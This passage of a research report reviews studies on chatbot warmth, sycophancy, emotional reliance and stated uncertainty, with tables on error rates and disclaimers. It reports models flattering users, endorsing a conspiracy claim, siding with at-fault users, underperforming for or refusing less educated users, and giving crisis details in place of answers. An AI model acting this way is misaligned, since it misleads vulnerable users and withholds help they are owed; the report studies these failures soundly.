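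The original and warm versions answered the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The warm versions were wrong more often on all four tasks, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 on general knowledge and 7.4 on average. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a claim that Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model corrected it, while the warm one replied that many people believe it and that declassified American documents support it.

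The paper's abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points. The average increases for the four tasks are all below 10 points, so the larger figures must describe particular models or kinds of question. The increase appears to have been smallest in GPT-4o, which made the fewest errors to begin with.

Even a 7-percentage-point increase in the error rate could matter more than a large change in trust. In the earlier arithmetic, user A gained 652.5 points from an AI that was wrong 5% of the time. If A became as trusting as B, the gain would fall by 155 points. If A's trust stayed the same but the error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points, the gain would fall by about 366 points. With the same increase in errors, user B would end up worse off than with no AI at all.

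The researchers also tested some questions with an added sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the AI, or the stakes. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, which the warm models were more likely to accept.

The warm models' error gap was not significantly larger when users expressed closeness to the AI, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration or deference. The test used one affectionate sentence, which is a poor substitute for months of conversation. But if the result holds more widely, a sad first-time user would get as many extra errors from a warm model as a sad user who has confided in it for a year.

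### Whether warmth caused the extra errors

Any further training can damage a model, so the retraining itself, rather than the warmth, might have caused the extra errors. To check this, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the warm models' extra errors.

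The cold models are a good but imperfect control, because a direct style might itself make answers more accurate. If retraining made the models less accurate and the cold style offset that loss, the comparison would overstate the harm from warmth. In October, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They retrained three small models on a larger set of similar conversations, with the replies either left unchanged or rewritten to be warm. This table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly.

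| | Original | Retrained, tone unchanged | Retrained, warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical questions | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| Qwen, medical questions | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| DeepSeek, medical questions | 68 | 58 | 59 |
| Llama, common misconceptions | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Qwen, common misconceptions | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| DeepSeek, common misconceptions | 73 | 70 | 71 |

Retraining caused nearly all the damage here, and warmth added almost nothing. But these models had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and retraining may damage small models more. That damage could also have hidden a smaller effect of warmth.

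Two other results from the same team suggest that warmth itself causes some of the errors. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without any retraining, lowered its general knowledge score from 73% to 62%, so damage from retraining can't explain that drop. The team also retrained the small models on examples that resembled the test questions. The warm versions' medical accuracy then stayed within 2 points, but all three did worse on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. That test has only 125 questions, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

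The loss may also be avoidable. GPT-4o-mini did best on general knowledge when instructed to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a retraining method that made models warmer and safer but modestly reduced their broad knowledge.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much, if at all, the friendliness of current products reduces their accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that companies may use more sophisticated training than the study did, and that messages combining a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare. They also expect many makers of companion apps to use simple retraining like the study's. People who confide in a small companion app may therefore face a higher error rate than those who confide in a leading general-purpose chatbot.

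### When the user is distressed

A person in distress may get worse answers even from a model that hasn't been made warmer. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions from ten standard tests. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six model versions they tried. The largest drop was in the original Llama model, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes gave details of crisis services instead of answering. Not getting an answer would frustrate someone who wanted to know whether two drugs interact, but it wouldn't lead them to take both, as a wrong answer could.

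On other tests, emotional remarks made all six versions more honest about their own beliefs and slightly less likely to agree with users' opinions. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that emotional additions to prompts changed accuracy by about 2% at most. So distress doesn't make models worse at everything, and the drop in medical reasoning may be specific to small models.

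Larger commercial models do seem to change their advice for distressed users. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them with scripted users about to make a rash decision. One was a 29-year-old office worker who earned about $75 a month from writing, had six months of savings, and wanted to quit to write full time. In one version, the user stated these facts over several messages without emotion. In another, the user added that they were burnt out and could only breathe when they wrote.

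An AI judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each model encouraged the decision. The average score rose from 18.6 without emotion to 31.5 with it. Five of the six models became more encouraging, including GPT-5.5 (8.0 to 21.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (25.0 to 47.6). Claude Opus 4.8's score did not change significantly.

Part of this increase may be harmless. Four of the eight items in the score measured encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone, so a model that gave a desperate person the same warnings in kinder words would have scored higher. An average of 31.5 also means most replies were still fairly discouraging. A better test would score the warnings separately, since a user who isn't warned could lose their savings.

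The same experiment bears on whether long conversations make a model more agreeable. Spreading the facts over several messages, without emotion, raised the score by 6.4 points compared with a single message, but this could have been chance, and a few messages can't show what happens over months. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model. If so, regular users would receive more errors simply because they use the AI more.

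### Advice that takes the user's side

The questions people ask also affect how often they get bad answers. Someone who confides in an AI will ask about quarrels and break-ups as well as medicines, and models are especially prone to sycophancy on personal matters. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

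That figure differs from the error rates for medical questions because a forum's verdict is an opinion. Every poster in the set was supposedly at fault, so any approval counted against the model, and the figure doesn't show how often the models wrongly criticise people who behaved well. But a model that sides with half of the people whom nearly everyone else thinks are wrong gives them little help in seeing their own faults.

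Cheng and colleagues then tested how such advice affects people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a critical model. After one conversation, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

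The critical model disapproved of what participants had done, and the study had no neutral model for comparison, so some of the difference may come from people accepting criticism rather than from flattery. Either way, participants moved towards whatever advice they got, much as they did with the trolley problem.

In another of the experiments, the researchers varied both the tone and the content of the advice. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were, but approval of their actions made a large difference with either tone. This fits the weak results for friendly wording in the trivia and flood-barrier experiments, and suggests that warmth does more harm when it changes what an AI tells people than when it changes only the tone.

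### Why people return to a sycophantic AI

The usual hypothesis is that people become attached to an AI and then accept its errors, but the errors could also be what they become attached to. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested something close to this second possibility in a three-week study of 1,364 Americans. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, while a fourth group had none. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

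People normally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale among those with the sycophantic AI than among those with the neutral one. Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of the difference, and finding the conversations helpful accounted for 48%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Feeling more certain about what to do didn't explain the difference. In this report's terms, the sycophantic AI gained relational trust more than it resolved people's doubts.

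The researchers randomly assigned the AI's style, but not how understood people felt, so the explanation is less certain than the shift itself. The shift was also small. Participants with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with other people.

They also said they were more likely to act on the AI's advice. This looks like overreliance, because a sycophantic AI had many chances to approve of bad ideas on these topics. But the advice often matched what people already wanted to do, so they might have done it anyway.

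If people choose the AI that makes them feel most understood, the most reliant users will tend to end up using the most sycophantic systems. In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three styles unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. With such sorting, a survey could find that reliant users receive more bad advice, even though their reliance had no effect on the AI's answers.

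### Whether some groups get less accurate answers

Models can also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting short descriptions of invented users before multiple-choice questions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the user was described as having little education or not being a native English speaker. The differences were smaller on science questions, and weren't significant for GPT-4.

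Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. It sometimes told users that the subject was outside their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that people who rate answers during training reward those that confirm what they already believe, especially when they know little about the subject.

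These models are more than two years old, and the descriptions were close to caricatures. Later work doesn't show a consistent disadvantage. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), a medical version of Llama predicted drug side effects more accurately for people with less education or unstable housing than for postgraduates. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports that one model answered a question about the security of the US-Mexico border with facts about enforcement for some users (average age 39) and facts about geography for others (average age 21). Both answers could be accurate, so this shows only that the content varied.

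None of these experiments described a user as lonely or attached to the AI. They matter here because an AI that a user regularly confides in receives far more information about them than a one-line description contains, and if it has a memory, it could wrongly treat them as unable to understand a full answer.

### The same answer for someone with more to lose

An answer that is reasonable for most people can be dangerous for a particular person. Skipping meals to lose weight, for example, may be safe for a healthy adult but risky for someone with diabetes who lives alone. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference in risk for health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

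They asked people with professional experience in health care or finance to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. An AI judge rated the safety of each answer twice on a 7-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. Answers averaged about 5, or "safe", for the generic user, but the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. They scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability.

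Giving the AI more personal facts only partly helped highly vulnerable clients. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, and with more facts the scores for this group rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the generic score. Scores were similar whether the facts were the ones professionals thought most relevant or the ones users said they would be most likely to mention. For health questions, the two lists of five shared 4.5 facts on average, so users seem to have a fair idea of what matters.

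The judge was OpenAI's o3 model, and nobody compared its ratings with those of human experts. An AI that reads about a client's debts and illness might mark down any answer, even one a doctor or financial adviser would consider adequate. The judge also had all 14 facts about the client, while the models giving the advice had at most five. The drop from 5 to 3 is therefore better evidence that context matters than it is of how much danger these users face.

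The study also tested only single questions, without memory. Someone who has written to an AI every evening for a year may have told it all 14 facts and many more. If the AI uses them well, emotional reliance could make its advice safer for that person. Kempermann and colleagues recommend testing longer conversations and memory, which would show whether this happens.

In the harm formula, vulnerability mainly increases the damage from each accepted mistake. It can also make an answer that is right for most people wrong for a particular user, such as advice to take ibuprofen given to someone on warfarin. These errors are hard to see in an overall error rate, because the people affected may be a small share of those who ask.

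### Who comes to rely on an AI for comfort

Higher stakes explain extra harm among reliant users only if vulnerable people are more likely to become reliant. That seems plausible, but the evidence is limited. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues cite recent surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, and note that the direction of causation is unclear. Unhappy people may turn to AI, the conversations may make people unhappier, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both.

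Loneliness is even harder to interpret, because comfort from an AI may reduce it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Liu and colleagues of companion chatbot users, in which one group, the "satisfied dependents", reported less loneliness but more problematic use. If some of them were very lonely before they started using chatbots, a survey taken afterwards would make reliant users look less vulnerable than they had been.

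Experiments show that people don't have to be lonely to start relying on an AI. In both the 28-day study that MIT researchers ran with OpenAI in 2025 and the four-week British trial, people assigned to discuss personal topics came to rely on AI more than the others. In the three-week American study, the shift towards the sycophantic AI was no larger among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI at the start. Nguyen and colleagues also describe companion users who came to depend on a chatbot for advice after it had repeatedly supported them.

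But assigning people to talk to an AI about their feelings removes their choice of whether to do so, and that choice matters outside an experiment. A person with a supportive partner may be just as capable of becoming reliant but rarely have a reason to start talking to an AI this way.

Attachment style, a person's habitual way of relating to those close to them, may affect that choice. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students who used ChatGPT. Students comfortable with closeness used it in addition to the people they already talked to. Those who avoided closeness used it to keep from showing weakness to a partner, and one said they might use it as a "crutch". All seven were in romantic relationships and none described themselves as anxiously attached, so the interviews provide no evidence about single people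 or those who constantly fear rejection.

Reliant users are also hard to identify by asking them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults who were dependent on AI chatbots with others who weren't. When asked whether they were emotionally dependent, both groups typically answered 1 out of 5, although the difference between the groups' answers was statistically significant. Lin and Hou cite a study in which 92.9% of students treated a chatbot as a companion in their conversations, but only 11.8% said they used one for companionship. If the same is true more widely, a survey of self-described reliant users would miss most reliant users.

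### Separating the bond from the circumstances

A large survey could find that emotionally reliant users suffer more harm from an AI's mistakes even if their reliance doesn't add to the harm. The table shows how, using invented numbers. Isolated people are more likely to be reliant, and 10% of isolated people are harmed in a year, compared with 2% of everyone else. Within each group, reliant users face the same risk as other users.

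| | Reliant users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 60 of 600 harmed (10%) | 20 of 200 harmed (10%) |
| Not isolated | 8 of 400 harmed (2%) | 16 of 800 harmed (2%) |
| All | 68 of 1,000 harmed (6.8%) | 36 of 1,000 harmed (3.6%) |

The reliant users as a whole suffer nearly twice as much harm, but only because more of them are isolated. Statisticians call this confounding. A company could still use reliance as a sign that a user may be isolated, but making the AI more distant wouldn't prevent any of this harm and might take away a source of comfort.

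Confounding can also hide a real effect. People with a serious illness may rely on an AI for comfort and also see a doctor every month, and the doctor may catch the AI's mistakes. Reliant users might then suffer no more harm than others, even if their reliance made them believe more of what the AI told them.

Researchers could start by comparing reliant users with other users in similar circumstances. They would have to record isolation, illness, debt and anxiety before people started using the AI, since later measurements could reflect its effects. They would also need to know which system each person used and what they asked, because a warmer model or more personal questions could raise the error rate. Even then, reliant users might differ from the others in some way that nobody had measured.

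An experiment could control for those unmeasured differences. Researchers could run the combined trial proposed earlier with equal numbers of isolated and well-connected people, randomly assigning half of each group to a relationship-building AI and half to a reserved one. Because everyone would judge the same low-stakes answers, the error rate and the stakes would be the same for every group.

If the bond matters, people with the relationship-building AI should accept more wrong answers than people with the reserved one, whether or not they are isolated. If only circumstances matter, isolated people might accept more wrong answers, but the type of AI would make no difference. The bond might also matter only for isolated people, who have nobody else to ask. That would be the hardest result to establish, because detecting an effect 10 points larger in isolated people than in others would take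 about 3,100 participants, each judging one answer. A simple comparison of the two AIs would need a quarter as many to detect a 10-point effect.

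## Does it help a reliant user when the AI says how sure it is?

An AI can warn people that an answer may be wrong without knowing anything about their feelings. If the chatbot in the opening example had said it was unsure about combining ibuprofen with warfarin, the person who wrote to it every evening might have read the leaflet. Such warnings can help only if they appear mostly on wrong answers and if people who find the AI comforting pay attention to them.

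### Confidence inside the model and in the reader's mind

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers. It claims to be 90% sure of 50 of them, and 40 of those (80%) are right. It claims to be 60% sure of the other 50, and 30 of those (60%) are right. The chatbot is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and perfectly calibrated in the second. Researchers often average these gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

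*expected calibration error = 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.05*

Good calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to check. A chatbot that is right 70% of the time and adds "I'm 70% sure" to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but its warnings are useless for this because they are all the same. A chatbot's confidence also has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

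*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. A model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. Users normally can't see this, so they infer from the model's wording how likely the answer is to be right. For three models that are now old, internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. On multiple-choice questions, these readers also overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at spotting errors, so a chatbot that writes long, thoughtful replies may seem more reliable than it is.

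The researchers then had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". When they analysed only the cases where this wording matched the models' internal confidence, they found that readers were better at judging which answers were right. But the readers' own answers didn't improve. When they rejected the AI's choice, they were right only 33% of the time. Most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer, so a user who rightly doubts a chatbot still needs another source.

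People can also take a model's wording to mean something it doesn't. In a set of science questions, GPT-4o's "I think" corresponded to a mean probability of 71% and its "I'm confident" to only 64.5%, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). But people rely more on answers that sound confident. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that 4% relied on an answer when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's".

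In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that current models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so their stated confidence tends to be too high where a warning would be most useful.

### A search assistant that admitted doubt

The best-known experiment on stated doubt is *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search assistant. The researchers adapted these answers from ones Microsoft's Copilot gave in 2023, and half were wrong. In one of the three groups, the assistant never expressed doubt. In the other two, it expressed doubt about half of its answers, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonally for the other ("There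 is uncertainty, but...").

| | No doubt | Impersonal doubt | First-person doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 78% | 75% | 58% |
| Right overall | 64% | 68% | 73% | 74% |
| Right when the AI was right | 89% | 89% | 90% | 78% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 33% | 40% | 48% | 65% |

First-person doubt significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. Each question had only two possible answers, so the last row also shows how often people accepted the AI's errors. People accepted 67% of wrong answers when the AI expressed no doubt and 52% when it expressed first-person doubt, and they accepted right answers no less often. This pattern would help user B, who accepted nearly everything. But people without AI still did best on the questions the AI got wrong, so doubt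 removed only part of the overreliance.

The effect on checking was less clear. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they opened links or searched the web. Within the first-person group, though, people reported doing their own search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

The researchers had added the doubts at random, so a doubtful answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The doubts probably worked by making people more careful in general. Even when the assistant sounded sure of a wrong answer, the group shown first-person doubts was right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that saw no doubts. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), so an assistant's maker might lose users to a chatbot that sounds surer of itself.

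Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, used a similar design with 192 people and answers from GPT-4o-mini, but displayed the uncertainty as scores and colours instead of words. None of the displays made people more accurate. Highlighting individual uncertain words in red made them agree with the AI more often (73%, compared with 67% with no uncertainty display). People who saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument checked less themselves, opening links for 32% of questions instead of 56%, perhaps because the answer seemed to have been checked already. The scores often showed too much confidence in wrong answers, so the experiment tested the displays that current methods can produce, not well-calibrated ones.

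Placing doubt accurately seems to matter a great deal. In a non-medical task described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers who knew the right answers placed doubts only on the wrong ones. People's acceptance of those wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of right answers barely changed. When the AI chose where to express doubt, 29 of its 42 doubts were about wrong answers. Acceptance of the wrong answers it doubted fell less, from 57% to 41%, which could have been chance. Acceptance of the right answers it doubted fell from 87% to 49%.

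As an AI improves, a larger share of the doubts it expresses are false alarms, because fewer of its answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and expresses doubt about 60% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. In 1,000 answers, it would express 30 justified doubts and about 48 unjustified ones. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. But users would learn that most of the doubted answers are right, and might start ignoring the doubts.

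### Whether medical answers still carry disclaimers

A disclaimer applies to everything the AI says, which avoids the problem of placement. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted how often the answers said that the AI was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. These disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and just under 1% from the 2025 models. Across all the years, they appeared in only 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, the category that includes the question about warfarin and ibuprofen.

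The decline is real but less alarming than it sounds. The 2022 figure came from only one model, and Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though that advice is still common. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models. About 85% recommended consulting a professional, while about 11% included a disclaimer. Mental health answers had more disclaimers than most other kinds in the earlier study too, so the 11% doesn't mean disclaimers are coming back.

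Many chatbots also display a permanent notice below the conversation, such as "AI can make mistakes", but it may have very little effect. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants still found AI content generally credible when a disclaimer warned that it could be inaccurate, and some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty. A banner at the top of the page had no more reported influence than no disclaimer, perhaps because people have learned to ignore banners.

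Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a more encouraging result in an experiment with 400 people. After each piece of advice from GPT-4o, one group saw a sentence reminding them to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. On hard logic questions, people who saw the reminder switched to wrong advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% without it, and they followed right advice slightly more often (71%, compared with 66%). Highlighting uncertain words also reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people seemed to follow less of the right advice too. Neither method helped people tell good advice from bad when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each person answered only four questions, whereas someone who chats every evening would see the reminder thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may stop noticing a fixed disclaimer over time.

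### A general warning, a specific doubt or someone to ask

The chatbot in the warfarin example could have added any of these sentences to its answer:

- "AI can make mistakes."
- "I'm not sure that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin."
- "Before you take any ibuprofen, ask a pharmacist and mention that you take warfarin."

The general warning applies equally to a film recommendation, so it doesn't show the user that this answer is more dangerous. The specific doubt identifies the claim to check but not how to check it. The last sentence gives the user a next step and someone to ask. This still protects them if the chatbot's doubt is mistaken, because a pharmacist can just as easily confirm good advice.

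*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) ranks answers in a similar order. An answer that only adds "please consult a doctor" scores 2 out of 5 for its handling of uncertainty. One that names the source of the doubt, such as a missing chest X-ray, scores 3. To get the top score, an answer must separate what is established from what is only possible and, where relevant, suggest a suitable next step. The rubric reflects its designers' view of good practice and doesn't show that patients act on such answers.

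*Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. This general warning improved their performance in only one experiment. Users may also not notice a tentative tone. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people fifteen medical answers from a chatbot. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. Disclaimers had no consistent effect on whether they intended to seek a second opinion. The answers differed in several ways at once, though, so the survey can't separate the effects of tone, disclaimers and accuracy.

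Research on other dangers also supports telling people what to do. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers on frightening messages, which worked better when they also explained how to respond. In their own experiment, they gave about 400 of their 500 participants cards that described the risks of AI, with examples from health conversations, but didn't include such guidance. The rest saw only the usual one-line notice. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, but didn't make people more confident overall about deciding when to rely on it. Those who knew more about AI felt surer after reading the cards, while those who disliked analytical thinking felt less sure.

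None of these experiments directly tested suggesting that the user ask a specific kind of professional, such as a pharmacist. This seems the most promising approach for a lonely user, who can ask a pharmacist even when there is nobody at home to ask. But the suggestion could become less effective if a chatbot adds it to every answer about health, as many already seem to do, judging by the figures on mental health.

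### How patients react when doctors admit uncertainty

Doctors also have to decide whether to tell patients who trust them how sure they are, and they often keep their doubts to themselves. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* describes a study in which trained actors posing as patients said they were worried about "something serious". "I don't know" was the least common response the researchers recorded. In another study, patients whose cancer was diagnosed late recalled that their GP had often given them a harmless explanation at first, without discussing alternatives.

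Admitting doubt doesn't reliably damage or build trust. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found that patients' reactions varied and that no way of expressing uncertainty was entirely good or bad. These reactions included engagement, frustration and anxiety, as well as trust and confidence in the doctor. In *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people watched videos of a doctor who expressed more or less doubt. Some took words like "likely" and "unlikely" as signs of honesty, while a few thought they showed a lack of confidence. Some also expected that patients who were told more about the uncertainty would be more likely to follow advice about when to return.

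*In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, an ethics paper, summarises palliative care research which found that patients prefer realistic information about how long they may live and regard it as important for trust. The paper notes that there is much less research on uncertain diagnoses, but argues that some worry is justified if it brings enough benefit, such as an earlier return to the doctor.

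A doctor who admits doubt can also order a test or see the patient again next week, but a chatbot's user is usually left alone with the doubt. The same words could therefore cause more anxiety coming from a chatbot, especially late at night when doctors' surgeries are closed. This is another reason for a chatbot to suggest a next step when it says it is unsure.

### When a doubt leads to more questions

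Asking for reassurance is harmless for most people, but it becomes a clinical problem when someone keeps asking for information about a threat after receiving it. This is common in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and in health anxiety, an excessive fear of illness. In *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?*, patients described seeking reassurance as hard to resist and time-consuming. Some used it to pass responsibility for a feared outcome to someone else.

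People keep seeking reassurance because it works, but only briefly. *A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* explains that each answer lowers anxiety, which makes the person more likely to ask again. Many people then begin to doubt the answer and look for another. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health* links reassurance seeking to intolerance of uncertainty, which some people manage by searching for medical information online or asking a professional.

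*The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026) points out that a chatbot fits easily into this cycle because it is fast, patient and agreeable. A friend would eventually tire of answering the same question. The paper suggests that therapists ask about AI use and help patients reduce it gradually, but nobody has yet tested whether this works.

For these users, "I'm not sure, but it's probably nothing" could provide enough relief to reward asking while leaving enough doubt to prompt another question. Removing the doubt wouldn't solve the problem, because confident reassurance also rewards asking and is dangerous when wrong. This argument is plausible given how the disorders work, but no study cited here measured whether a chatbot's hedging increases repeated questions.

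Asking repeatedly can also expose a user to false reassurance, even if the AI usually admits its doubt. Suppose a chatbot correctly says it is unsure about a changing mole in nine conversations out of ten, but says in the other that the mole is harmless. Someone who asks in five separate conversations has a 41% chance of getting the false reassurance at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), if the answers are independent. A frightened person may well stop asking then. An AI that recognised the repeated question could recommend the same next step again instead of generating a new opinion.

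### What an attached user might make of it

No published study appears to have tested whether people who are more attached to an AI respond differently when it states its uncertainty. Some indirect evidence suggests they might ignore it. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people rated how comfortable they were using AI and ordinary web search for different purposes. The risk cards reduced their preference for AI for medical questions but had no detectable effect on their preference for AI for emotional companionship.

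That could be ideal for a reliant user, who would keep the source of comfort and take questions about medicines elsewhere. But the participants were a general sample who rated separate, invented scenarios, and web search is a poor substitute for companionship. Someone who asks about a medicine halfway through a conversation about their divorce may not separate comfort from medical advice as clearly. McAllister's account of close relationships predicts that they would dismiss a doubt about the AI's reliability as they would dismiss one of its mistakes.

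A friendly presentation may have a similar effect on its own. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India, using cases that were hard to judge. The workers rejected only 6% of the right advice from a chatbot that presented itself as a friend, compared with 11% to 29% for the others. A more distant chatbot that spoke for the health department was better at helping them resist wrong advice. The study varied the chatbots' manner, but not the workers' attachment or how much doubt the chatbots expressed.

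An attached user might instead take the doubt as candour and trust the AI more. Some patients reacted this way to doctors, as did some readers of AI disclaimers. This would be useful if the user then checked the doubtful answers. It could be harmful if they concluded that an AI this honest would always warn them and stopped checking answers that came without a warning.

In the experiment where the AI chose which answers to doubt, its doubts may have made users trust its other answers more. Acceptance of the errors it failed to flag rose from 56% to 62%, while acceptance of the errors it flagged fell by about 16 points. If both changes were real, the doubts would reduce the total number of accepted errors as long as the AI flagged more than about 27% of them. The AI would need to flag a larger share for a user whose trust in its other answers rose more. If that user's acceptance of unflagged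 errors also rose by 16 points, the AI would have to flag more than half of its errors to reduce the total accepted. The search assistant experiment didn't show this side effect, but its participants had used the assistant for only about twenty minutes.

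## How could an AI be trained to take a user's reliance into account?

If attached users do pay less attention to an AI's doubts, its developers could train it to respond differently to those users. They would first have to decide which part of the reply to change. Suppose a chatbot is 85% sure that a cough medicine is safe with someone's blood pressure tablets. User A rejects about half of its wrong answers, while user B feels closer to it and acts on nearly all of them. The chatbot's replies to A and B could differ in five ways.

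| What varies | Reply to user A | Reply to user B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | "It's safe." | "It's dangerous." |
| Stated confidence | "I'm about 85% sure it's safe." | "I'm about 60% sure it's safe." |
| Answering threshold | "It's probably safe." | "I don't know whether it's safe." |
| Prominence of doubts | The doubt comes in the last line | The doubt comes in the first line |
| Second opinion | "A pharmacist can confirm this." | "Please ring a pharmacist before you take any." |

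Changing the truth would be self-defeating, because the reply to B would be wrong 85% of the time. Understating confidence may make B more careful, but it makes the chatbot badly calibrated for B, who could no longer tell an answer that is 85% likely to be right from one that is 60% likely. The other three changes don't require the chatbot to misreport anything. Most of the relevant research is about the answering threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which answering does more good than abstaining (declining to give a definite answer).

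### When to answer and when to abstain

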